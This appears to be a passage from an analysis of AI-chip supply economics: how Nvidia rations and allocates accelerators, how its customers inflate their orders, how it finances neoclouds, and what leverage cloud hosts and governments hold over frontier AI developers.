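Owning shares in a customer could make Nvidia somewhat less willing to help that customer's rivals. Rey and Tirole discuss a model by Cestone and White in which a financier is tempted to fund several competing companies. If the financier owns shares in the first company it funds, it bears part of the loss it causes by funding a competitor. But a chipmaker that owns shares in several competing developers, as Nvidia does, has less reason to favour any one of them.

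### Why charge less than customers would pay?

A supplier that can't make more chips can still raise its price until orders match supply. It may keep the price lower to protect its reputation. Customers spend years writing software for one company's chips and billions on buildings to house them. After that, the supplier could raise its price by almost as much as switching would cost them. Keeping prices steady during a shortage gives customers some reason to trust that the supplier won't exploit them later.

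Suppose a supplier with annual sales of 100 raises its price by 20% for one year and earns an extra 20. If a tenth of its customers leave as a result, and it makes 75% profit on sales, it loses 7.5 every year afterwards. Three years after the price rise ends, it has lost 22.5, more than the 20 it gained.

Gilbert and Klemperer (2000), in *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing*, found another reason to keep the price low. Rationing can be more profitable than a price that matches demand to supply if customers have to make unrecoverable investments before they can use the product.

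Suppose a supplier has 100 accelerator chips and charges everyone the same price. A leading developer wants 80 and will pay up to $65,000 each. A smaller developer also wants 80 and will pay up to $60,000 each, but it must first spend $200,000 preparing its data centre. At any price below $60,000, the two want more chips than the supplier has. At $60,000 or more, the smaller developer can't recover its $200,000, so it stays out. Without rationing, the supplier earns the most by charging $65,000 and selling 80 chips to the leader, for $5.2 million.

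If the supplier instead charges $56,000 and gives each developer 50 chips, the smaller one gains $4,000 on each chip and just recovers its $200,000 investment. The supplier sells all 100 chips for $5.6 million. If it filled the leader's order first, the smaller developer would get only 20 chips. The price would then have to fall to $50,000 for the smaller developer to recover its investment, and the supplier would take in $5 million.

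The supplier would earn even more, $6.2 million, if it could charge the leader $65,000 each for 80 chips and the smaller developer $50,000 each for 20. The argument for rationing is therefore strongest when the supplier can't easily charge different customers different prices. It also depends on the supplier keeping its word, because the supplier would be tempted to raise the price once the smaller developer has built its data centre.

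Gilbert and Klemperer apply the same idea to buyers, who may do better by buying partly from a more expensive second supplier. A developer that buys some of its chips from AMD may pay more for them, but it gives AMD a reason to keep investing.

### Five ways to divide 100 chips

A supplier that rations its chips needs a rule for dividing them. Suppose it has 100 chips, a leader orders 80 and four rivals order 20 each, so orders add up to 160. The leader can get between 20 and 80 chips, depending on the rule. The last two columns show what happens if the leader doubles its order to 160 while its rivals' orders don't change.

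| Rule | Leader | Four rivals together | Leader after doubling | Rivals after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid, leader bids most | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| First come, first served, leader first | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| First come, first served, leader last | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Equal division | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Proportional cuts | 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Selling to the highest bidder favours whichever developer can earn the most from each chip. First come, first served favours whoever plans furthest ahead, which may have helped Nvidia get wafers from TSMC before Google asked for more. If the leader can get 80 of 100 chips under either rule, it has no reason to order 160 unless it wants to keep the other 20 from its rivals.

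Under equal division, each company gets 20 chips, which fills the rivals' orders but only a quarter of the leader's. If a company wants less than an equal share, the others divide what is left, so if one rival needed only 10 chips, the leader would get 30.

A supplier that wanted to prevent any customer from dominating might choose this rule, but a leader could get around it by ordering through several cloud companies. If the leader split its order equally among five of them, the supplier would see nine customers and give each about 11 chips. The leader would get about 56 in total, more than under proportional cuts.

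Equal division gives companies in separate markets no reason to exaggerate their needs, but *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition* (Cho and Tang, 2014) found that companies may still exaggerate when they compete with one another. In the example, the rival that needs only 10 chips could order 20 to keep the extra 10 from the leader.

Proportional cuts fill 62.5% of every order, so the leader gets 50 chips and each rival gets 12.5. This is the only rule in the table that lets the leader get more of the chips it can use by ordering more, even though the rule looks neutral. If the leader orders 160, it gets 66.7 chips and its rivals drop to 8.3 each. It would have to order 320 to get all 80 chips it wants.

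Some suppliers allocate supply by past sales instead. General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard have all done this (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*). If the leader bought 40% of last year's chips, it gets 40% of this year's, whatever it orders. But a newcomer gets nothing, and customers may buy more than they need in quiet years to earn a larger allocation later. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere) studies this rule in the car industry, where it is called "turn-and-earn".

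### Why orders exaggerate demand

If the leader's rivals also double their orders, total orders rise to 320 and the allocation returns to 50 chips for the leader and 12.5 for each rival. The supplier now has orders for twice as many chips, though nobody needs more than before.

Lee and colleagues showed that customers can inflate their orders even when every one of them behaves sensibly. In their model, identical shops place orders before they know how much a manufacturer will produce. A shop loses sales if it gets too little and pays for storage if it gets too much. If the manufacturer cuts orders proportionally in a shortage, each shop orders more than it would if supply were unlimited. Lariviere and Cachon, in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation*, found that there may be no stable point at which customers stop raising their orders.

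The exaggeration can grow as orders pass from one company to the next. If a developer needs 100 accelerators, and the developer, a cloud company and a server maker each add 20%, Nvidia receives an order for 173.

Evidence from real shops suggests a smaller effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined data on 3,251 products over 1,370 days from 73 stores served by a single supplier. When supplies ran short, stores rushed to build up stocks. Shipments from the supplier varied more than sales to customers, and the stockpiling widened this gap by 6% to 19%.

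*Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms* reports an experiment in which participants changed their orders more often, and by larger amounts, under proportional cuts than under equal division. One of the researchers wrote for ZLC, a logistics institute, that problems at a large Western European dairy company, which was using proportional cuts, prompted the work.

Binding contracts make exaggerating orders riskier. Suppose the leader needs 80 chips but orders 160, and supply unexpectedly rises to 240. The supplier can then fill every order, and under a take-or-pay contract the leader must pay for all 160. Suppliers can also limit how far customers may change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe a contract in which a buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then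 buy the final amount. A buyer that started at 100 could still end between about 60 and 150.

Nvidia's estimate of unmet demand comes from customers' forecasts, which are less binding than orders. On the August figures, Nvidia could fill 85% of forecast demand in fiscal 2028. If customers had overstated their needs by 10%, it could fill 93.5% of true demand, and if they had overstated them by 18%, there would be no shortage. Rising rents on old GPUs make that unlikely, since a company that only wanted a better place in Nvidia's queue would have no reason to pay them.

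Cachon and Lariviere (1999) found in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that a supplier may also build more capacity under an allocation rule that encourages customers to inflate their orders than under one that makes them order honestly. Its capacity will still look far too small compared with its orders. TSMC's customers could therefore complain that it is expanding too slowly even if it is building the right amount. This gave C.C. Wei good reason to ask cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses before he relied on his customers' forecasts.

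## Does Nvidia spread its chips on purpose?

Nvidia has good reasons to want many customers, but that doesn't prove it divides its chips with that aim. It could also end up with many customers by filling orders strictly in the order they arrived, or by selling to anybody able to pay. The difference matters to a developer that wants to lock up supply. If Nvidia deliberately spreads its chips, it will at some point stop filling a leader's orders, whereas with a simple queue the leader only has to order early.

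### Huang's account of the queue

In his April interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang described how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The customer has no claim on any chips until it places a purchase order. Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out", but may serve somebody else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready.

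Patel suggested that Nvidia gives chips to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure they exist, and asked Huang whether he agreed that this was "fracturing the market". Huang rejected the premise. He also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because customers should be able to rely on a quoted price even if demand then soars. On an earnings call in February 2024, he had similarly said that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in allocating them to a data centre that wasn't ready.

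The exception for unfinished data centres gives Nvidia some discretion. Suppose it makes 1,000 racks a quarter, and two customers order 1,000 each, one a month before the other. If the first customer's building won't have power until next quarter, Nvidia can serve the second customer first without delaying the first. If the building will have power halfway through this quarter, the first customer loses about six weeks by waiting for the next batch. Nvidia decides whether that building counts as ready, and outsiders can't check its decision.

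One known case fits the rule. In December 2023, Nvidia redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X, Elon Musk's social media company, and gave Tesla some of X's later places in the queue. After CNBC reported the swap, citing internal Nvidia emails, Musk said Tesla had no place to turn the chips on. But Musk ran both companies and had asked for the swap, so the case doesn't show how Nvidia treats customers that compete with each other.

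A better-known story suggests that personal appeals help. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Huang told Patel that the dinner took place but the begging didn't, and that they "just had to place an order". Still, The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang has "always kept a close eye" on how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud companies. This is weak evidence that Nvidia uses some judgement rather than just filling orders in turn, but it doesn't show what Nvidia is trying to achieve.

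Huang says Nvidia also favors American AI labs. He told Patel that they are the first to hear about its newest technology and "have the first chance to buy it". He said in December, in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the US Senate Banking Committee, that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. This preference helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, so it doesn't hold back whichever of them is ahead.

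If Huang's description is accurate, the queue does little to protect a leader's rivals. Huang said Nvidia would accept an order for $100 billion of equipment as readily as one for a single graphics card. A $100 billion order would account for about 15% of the data-centre revenue that Nvidia's outlook implies for fiscal 2028.

### Helping customers into the queue

Even if its queue were neutral, Nvidia could still be spreading its chips on purpose, because it helps some companies join the queue. Huang said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius wouldn't be where they are. Dwarkesh Patel asked how this fitted with Huang's claim that Nvidia doesn't favour neoclouds to prop them up. Huang replied that they come to Nvidia for help, and that it invests if they have a business plan and expertise but need money to get started.

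Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, wrote in October 2023 that Nvidia's allocation depended partly on whether a customer planned to design its own AI chips or buy from other suppliers, and on whether it also bought Nvidia's networking equipment. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave were getting a much larger share of the GPUs they wanted than Amazon was. On this view, Nvidia was using the shortage to build up cloud companies that would never compete with it.

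In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) also thinks that Nvidia's best defence against custom chips is a varied set of buyers. He points out that hyperscalers buy Nvidia's hardware while designing replacements for it, whereas neoclouds depend on it. But he is arguing about what Nvidia should do, and he offers no evidence of what it intends.

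Nvidia supports neoclouds by investing in them, renting computing power from them and guaranteeing part of their revenue. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, through April 2032, any capacity CoreWeave couldn't rent out, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026 it added $2 billion to its investment in CoreWeave.

The newer guarantees work a little differently. Suppose a neocloud's building would bring in $1 billion a year if fully rented (the figures here are invented). Nvidia guarantees $600 million of that in return for a quarter of any rent above it. If the building fills up, Nvidia pays nothing and receives $100 million. If tenants pay only $400 million, Nvidia makes up the missing $200 million. The bank can therefore count on the neocloud receiving at least $600 million a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Kress said in August that "independent capital still underwrites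 every deal on its own merits", so a neocloud also has to convince its lenders.

This form of support does the most to spread computing power among AI developers, because the neocloud no longer needs a single large tenant, which would probably be a hyperscaler or a frontier developer.

But the sums are modest by Nvidia's standards. Its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, according to the South Korean news report *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것* (박, 2026). The October figure equals about two months of Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers. Nvidia doesn't have to pay until a neocloud has financed its equipment and the data centre is running, and it can reduce or cancel some of the commitments. The commitments may still support much larger purchases, because banks lend against them.

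Nvidia's financial guarantees are much larger. The most it could owe under them rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion over the same three months. Most of that total probably comes from its guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's campus at Portsmouth, Ohio. Nvidia has therefore taken its largest single risk for the developer with the most compute, which is hard to explain if it is trying to stop any one developer from pulling ahead.

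### Investing in every lab

Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers. According to press reports, it has put up to $30 billion into OpenAI and up to $10 billion into Anthropic. It owns part of xAI as well. In an August analysis of Nvidia's results, Tunguz (2026) gave a total of $101 billion for its shares in AI companies that buy its chips, including neoclouds and smaller startups.

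Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners: "when I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them." He cited Nvidia's own history. When it started, about 60 companies were making 3D graphics chips, and Nvidia's first design was so wrong that anyone picking a winner would have ranked it last, but it was the only one to survive.

This is the closest Huang came to describing a policy of spreading chips, but investing in every lab doesn't keep them equal. If the press reports are right, Nvidia could invest three times as much in OpenAI as in Anthropic, and it invests far less in smaller labs than in either. Huang said OpenAI needed that much because it hadn't yet gone public. Nvidia seems to have matched its investments to what each lab could use, which helps the larger labs stay large.

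Nvidia can also favour customers by giving them more engineering help. Huang said it assigns an "insane" number of engineers to AI labs, and that they often make a lab's models run 50% faster, or even two or three times as fast. For a lab with 100,000 GPUs, a 50% speed-up across all its work would add as much capacity as another 50,000 GPUs. Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides its engineers' time, and chip sales figures wouldn't show it.

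### Where the chips went

If Nvidia were limiting chip sales to its largest customers, its sales figures might show it. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue from hyperscalers separately from the rest, which comes from neoclouds, AI developers, governments and other businesses. The October 2026 figures come from Tunguz.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers ($bn) | Other customers ($bn) | Others' share |
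|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| October 2024 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 49% |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

Nvidia didn't protect its smaller customers' share in 2025. Between July and October, hyperscalers increased their purchases by $11 billion, while everyone else's fell by almost $1 billion. If Nvidia had kept the other customers' share at 52%, it would have sold them about $26 billion of equipment in the October quarter instead of $16 billion.

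The pattern then reversed. Between January and April 2026, the other customers bought $12.1 billion more than in the previous quarter, and hyperscalers only $0.8 billion more. Nvidia could have produced this jump by selling to whoever was ready for the chips, because neoclouds were opening a great deal of new capacity in 2026 and frontier developers were starting to build their own data centres. That quarter alone therefore doesn't show that Nvidia had decided to hold hyperscalers back.

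Nvidia moved one company from the second group to the first during 2026, but it adjusted the earlier figures to match, so the move doesn't explain the swings. According to Fortune (2026), Kress presented her August forecast of a roughly even split as evidence of broad demand and didn't call it a target.

The figures are also a poor guide to which developers end up with the compute. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so a hyperscaler was in effect using many of the GPUs that Nvidia sold to a neocloud. OpenAI rents from both hyperscalers and neoclouds. Even if Nvidia divided its chips among 20 cloud companies, most of the chips could still be running one developer's models.

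### Who the largest customers are

Nvidia's annual and quarterly reports give the share of any direct customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, without naming it.

| Period | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 13% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% |
| First half of fiscal 2026 | 20%, 15% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | 16%, 15%, 13% |

Nvidia's three largest direct customers accounted for 34% of revenue in fiscal 2025 and 44% in the first half of fiscal 2027. Many direct customers are server makers, so the increase may only mean that a few of them won more of the assembly work. It does not necessarily contradict the idea that Nvidia spreads its sales.

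Nvidia has occasionally estimated how much of its revenue comes from companies further down the supply chain. In fiscal 2024, one indirect customer, which analysts generally took to be Microsoft, accounted for about 19% of its revenue. In its 2025 filings, Nvidia also mentioned an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", probably OpenAI, that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Neither disclosure suggests a low limit on how many chips one company can get.

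OpenAI's planned purchases point the same way, since 3 gigawatts a year would be roughly 18% of what Nvidia could supply in 2027.

The latest of these figures are for July. Nvidia missed the deadline for its October quarterly report after finding serious weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). It planned to file within a five-day extension. Nvidia also said investors could no longer rely on its auditor's earlier approval of those controls. This warrants some caution about its accounts, but weak controls don't in themselves mean the revenue figures are wrong.

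### Spreading, queueing or just selling?

Three explanations could account for Nvidia's behaviour, and some of the evidence counts against each of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate spreading | Nvidia limits its largest customers and favours those that don't design chips | Support for neoclouds during a shortage; SemiAnalysis's account of 2023 | Hyperscalers' 69% share in October 2025; the size of the OpenAI guarantee |
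| A plain queue | Deliveries follow order dates and readiness, whoever the buyer is | Huang's account; large swings between customer groups | The first chance for American labs; Nvidia's funding of some buyers |
| Ordinary pursuit of sales | Nvidia helps whoever will buy more as a result, and stops when the risk is too high | Help for large and small buyers; stricter financing terms in November | No auction during a shortage; help for neoclouds when every chip would sell anyway |

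The explanations are compatible, since Nvidia could deliver chips through a fair queue and still choose which buyers to help join it. But its spending on neoclouds during a shortage needs explaining. If Nvidia can fill only 85 of every 100 orders, a new neocloud makes the queue longer without increasing sales.

The shortage of powered buildings is one possible reason. A neocloud that finds a site with electricity gives Nvidia somewhere to install chips that might otherwise wait. In November Kress said that neoclouds seeking support must bring a powered building and their own capital, which suggests that Nvidia values them partly for their sites. The other likely reason is that Nvidia wants them as customers when chips are plentiful again. Planning for future sales is ordinary business, but it is also very close to what people mean by deliberately spreading chips.

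If Nvidia only wanted sales, it would gladly sell a hyperscaler more chips, but if it wanted to keep its customers divided, it would be reluctant, especially if the hyperscaler was designing its own chip. Nvidia welcomed Amazon's plan to install 2 million more GPUs, even though Amazon has its own chip, Trainium. This looks more like ordinary selling, though Nvidia may have calculated that refusing would only push Amazon further towards Trainium.

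Nvidia's refusal to auction its chips is harder to interpret. A company interested only in this quarter's revenue would raise prices until the queue disappeared. Nvidia plans to charge more from early 2027, but apparently through a general increase rather than through bidding. An auction would favour the richest buyers, so fixed prices help smaller ones. Fixed prices also protect Nvidia's reputation, which is the reason Huang gave.

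An ordinary interest in long-term sales probably explains most of what Nvidia does, while something like Huang's queue decides who gets chips first. Nvidia probably also welcomes being less dependent on hyperscalers because of neoclouds, and this may have mattered more in 2023 and 2024, when the smaller customers' share was highest. There is much less evidence that Nvidia tries to keep frontier developers evenly matched. It finances several of them, including the largest, which can also rent capacity from the neoclouds Nvidia supports.

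The best test would compare each order's date with its delivery date. If neoclouds regularly received chips before hyperscalers that had ordered earlier and had buildings ready, Huang's account would be wrong. Nvidia has these records but hasn't published them.

### Complaints about rewards and punishments

More seriously, some critics accuse Nvidia of punishing customers who deal with its competitors. Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the chip startup Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that many potential customers would deny having met his company if Nvidia found out, because they feared Nvidia would delay their orders. Ross was trying to sell a competing chip, and he described buyers' fears rather than a documented delay. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross in December 2025.

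A threat like this would be hard for outsiders to detect. During a shortage every customer waits, so one whose order arrives three months late can't tell whether Nvidia is punishing it or is short of memory. The customer also has a strong reason not to complain. Because customers can't tell the difference, fear of punishment could influence them even if Nvidia never punished or threatened anyone.

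The largest buyers don't seem afraid to use chips from Nvidia's rivals. OpenAI has ordered chips from AMD and Broadcom, and Nvidia is still guaranteeing OpenAI's rent. Anthropic relied mainly on Google's and Amazon's chips when Nvidia agreed to invest in it. Crusoe, a smaller buyer and one of the neoclouds Dwarkesh Patel named, announced in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD chips, and Nvidia took part in its funding round that October.

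These cases make a general policy of punishment unlikely in 2025 and 2026. They don't rule out milder pressure, or harsher treatment of companies too small to make the news. SemiAnalysis was also describing 2023, when customers had fewer good alternatives and Nvidia had less to lose by annoying them.

Examples of Nvidia rewarding loyalty are easier to find. OpenAI got Nvidia's guarantee at Portsmouth in return for accepting only Nvidia's AI systems in the first phase. A developer that wanted to use AMD's chips there wouldn't have got the same help.

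### What regulators have looked into

Since at least 2023, competition authorities have been asking how Nvidia allocates its chips. In its annual report of February 2024, Nvidia said regulators in the European Union, Britain and China had requested information about its GPU sales and its "efforts to allocate supply". The French competition authority had also collected information from it.

In June 2024, the French authority published an opinion on the generative AI industry that listed ways chip suppliers might abuse their position, including restricting supply, imposing unfair contract terms and discriminating between customers. The authority also expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, but it didn't find that Nvidia had committed any of the listed abuses. The next month, Reuters reported that the authority was preparing to charge Nvidia.

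Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Department of Justice was examining whether Nvidia penalised buyers that didn't use its chips exclusively, and whether it offered better supply and prices to customers that used only its chips or bought complete systems. Nvidia said it won business on merit and that customers were free to choose other products. It also denied having received a subpoena.

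China went further, though on a different matter. In September 2025 its regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020. Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The regulator gave few details. By then, American export controls had stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so the finding is only weak evidence of how Nvidia treats customers it is free to supply.

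By the end of 2025, none of the American or European inquiries had publicly found that Nvidia allocated its chips unfairly. This is only modest evidence in Nvidia's favour, because competition cases often take many years and most of the inquiries were at an early stage.

Selling to many customers, or lending money to small ones, is rarely illegal, even if the seller does it to avoid depending on large ones. A dominant company takes a much greater legal risk if it refuses to supply customers because they also deal with a competitor. In 1951 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Lorain Journal, an Ohio newspaper that had turned away advertisers who also used a local radio station. If Nvidia delayed orders from companies that bought AMD's chips, its conduct would look much like the newspaper's.

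### Has anything changed since November?

Huang's 11-day absence was too short to show what another chief executive would do. Nvidia was delivering equipment customers had ordered long before. Kerravala reported that Kress, who stood in for Huang, told investors it was "business as usual".

Kress did take a firmer line on financing. She said Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in supporting neoclouds. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026) quotes her calling neoclouds "increasingly important" but promising "a very strong look" at which of them Nvidia would help to finance. In trading after the results, CoreWeave's shares rose 9%, Iren's 10% and Nebius's 11%, which suggests investors didn't expect Nvidia to abandon neoclouds.

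Tunguz connects the tighter terms with the fall in the smaller customers' share of revenue, from 45.3% to 44.1%, but the timing doesn't support this well. The quarter ended on October 25, more than three weeks before Kress spoke, and the commitments to neoclouds had also fallen by then. If Nvidia was already becoming more selective, it started doing so while Huang was in charge. A change this small may also just reflect which data centres opened that month.

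The board's investigation could have more lasting effects. Its independent directors are examining whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips, broke American law or company policy. They are also looking at the relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at the server maker Supermicro, according to Dina. These questions concern personal conduct and export controls, and the directors haven't said they are examining how Nvidia divides its chips among American developers.

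When Nvidia reinstated Huang, it said it would appoint a chief compliance officer. It has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The officer and the committee will probably look most closely at sales to foreign cloud companies, some of which are neoclouds. Stricter checks could delay those companies' orders and move American hyperscalers and AI labs up the queue, even if Nvidia did not intend to favour them.

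## Could suppliers or governments use chips to hold a leader back?

Nvidia seems willing to sell a leading developer as many chips as it orders early enough. But frontier developers rent much of their compute, so a cloud company could still hold one back by delivering late, raising prices or keeping the chips for its own models. A government could also decide who may buy chips.

### How a host can squeeze its tenant

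Late delivery is the easiest way to hold a leader back, because data centres often open late anyway. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and plans to have 400 a year later. One host has promised 100 of the 300 new units but delivers them three months late. The developer ends the year with 300 units, about two and a half months behind its plan.

If computing capacity arrives late, the tenant may not be able to tell whether its host delayed it on purpose. Anthropic has warned investors that suppliers might deliver late if they lose their outside financing, and a host that wanted to slow Anthropic down could give the same explanation. Anthropic doesn't accuse any supplier of doing this.

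A host can also ask for more money when a contract comes up for renewal, or when either side becomes free to leave. SpaceX will be able to do this to Anthropic from early 2027, by which time Anthropic expects to be paying it about $3.1 billion a month. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June, when the deal was smaller, that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. A 10% price increase would come to $3.7 billion a year, so Anthropic might well pay it rather than move.

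A developer that rents computing capacity is especially vulnerable to pressure from its suppliers when it has underestimated its own growth. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had to limit its customers' usage and turned to a competitor's data centre because it needed more than 300 megawatts within a month.

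Hosts also learn a lot about their tenants. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, Forlini reported. A host that knows when a rival needs a large block of chips for its next model can tell when a delay would hurt that rival most.

### Google serves DeepMind first

Google gives its own AI research priority. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that Google first allocates the TPUs it needs "to compete at the frontier" (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Google Cloud then uses most of its TPUs and GPUs to run Google's own models for customers. For customers who want the chips themselves, Google is increasingly looking to put TPUs in those customers' data centres or other companies' data centres.

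Pichai said more bluntly in an October podcast that Google DeepMind gets first claim on computing power and that Google is "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He didn't say how much revenue Google is forgoing or how many cloud customers go without capacity. Google considers existing commitments when it plans its cloud capacity, so the policy probably hurts new customers more than Anthropic, which already has a contract.

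Google has also limited a competitor's use of its models. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google couldn't supply all the computing capacity Meta wanted for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and had capped Meta's use. Meta, which had been using Gemini to find scams and harmful content, told staff to use AI more sparingly and moved more of the work to its own model, Muse Spark (Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*).

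Google's cap on Meta looks more like the result of a shortage than an attempt to hold back a rival. Google restricted several other customers too, though Meta was hit particularly hard, and Google was so short of compute that it had agreed to pay SpaceX for some. Meta was also paying to use a finished model, not renting chips to train its own. The cap therefore inconvenienced Meta's moderation teams but didn't directly reduce the compute Meta had for research.

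OpenAI's early dependence on Microsoft is a closer example of a host slowing a leader. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. In October 2024, the New York Times reported that some OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft wasn't providing enough computing power. Microsoft had little reason to withhold it, since it had invested billions in OpenAI and earned money from its models. But OpenAI could still run short because its contract kept it from freely buying computing power elsewhere. Microsoft replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity, then gave that up in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

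Elon Musk has made the most explicit threat. In May 2026, after SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The software developer Simon Willison commented in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. The condition didn't appear in the companies' press release, according to Fortune (2026), so it may not have been in the contract.

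SpaceX won't need such a clause from early 2027, when it can end the rental on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Musk said he was comfortable renting out Colossus 1 because SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. That reason would no longer apply if SpaceX needed more computing capacity than Colossus 2 could provide.

### What restrains a host

Contracts protect a tenant's money better than its access to chips. If a host delivers late, it doesn't receive the rent, and if it seriously breaches the contract, Anthropic can leave. But neither remedy gives Anthropic any chips that quarter.

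Anthropic's rent gives some hosts a stronger reason than others not to cut it off. Anthropic apparently provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and full delivery would raise that to about half if SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average roughly $17 billion a year, or about 17% of Google Cloud's revenue at its second-quarter rate. During a shortage, though, either host could rent the machines to someone else. SpaceX would lose a few weeks' rent while it changed tenants, and might have to accept a lower price if no other customer wanted such a large block.

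Owning shares in a tenant gives a host only a limited reason not to squeeze it. Suppose a squeeze costs Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion, and the host owns 14% of the company, just under the cap on Google's stake. The host loses $1.4 billion on its shares. Leaving aside lost rent and legal costs, it still benefits overall if its own models gain more than $1.4 billion from the customers Anthropic loses. Google could easily gain that much because it has its own frontier model. Amazon's models are weaker, so most of those customers would probably go to other companies.

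A host can also own part of its tenant's rival. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and agreed the next month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Its shareholdings therefore gave it more reason to favour OpenAI than to protect Anthropic. But Zinner says Microsoft, Google and Amazon all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or to put in their products, so limiting Anthropic's compute could make those products worse.

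Competition between hosts should protect a tenant best, since a host can't easily impose bad terms on a developer that can leave. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work between Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips at different cloud companies. It has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the equipment. Forlini reported that the rent on these five-year leases totals $125.2 billion. Anthropic will still depend on these partners, but not all of them train rival models.

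In 2026, though, a tenant that wants to leave has few alternatives. Pichai said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese article about the same podcast, reports that the interviewer also mentioned a claim that Amazon's chief executive had described cloud compute as sold out until 2028. The interviewer got that claim from a venture capitalist, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

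The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out spare servers. But a frontier developer would have to rent from many startups to replace a site like Colossus 1, and it couldn't easily train one large model on machines scattered across different locations.

A host could therefore delay a leader by several months if it acted at the right moment. It would struggle to do more, because leading developers now rent from several competing hosts. Smaller developers with only one host are much more vulnerable.

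### What can a government order?

The United States has more power over AI chips than any other country, but has used only some of it. That power comes from being home to Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and from export rules that also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

| Measure | What it allows | Use on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | The Commerce Department can block or limit exports by country, buyer or use | Often since October 2022, mainly against China |
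| GAIN AI Act | Sellers would have to serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo | None; Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025 |
| Defense Production Act | The president can make companies fill defence orders first and can allocate scarce materials | No publicly known order had divided accelerators among AI developers by the end of 2025 |

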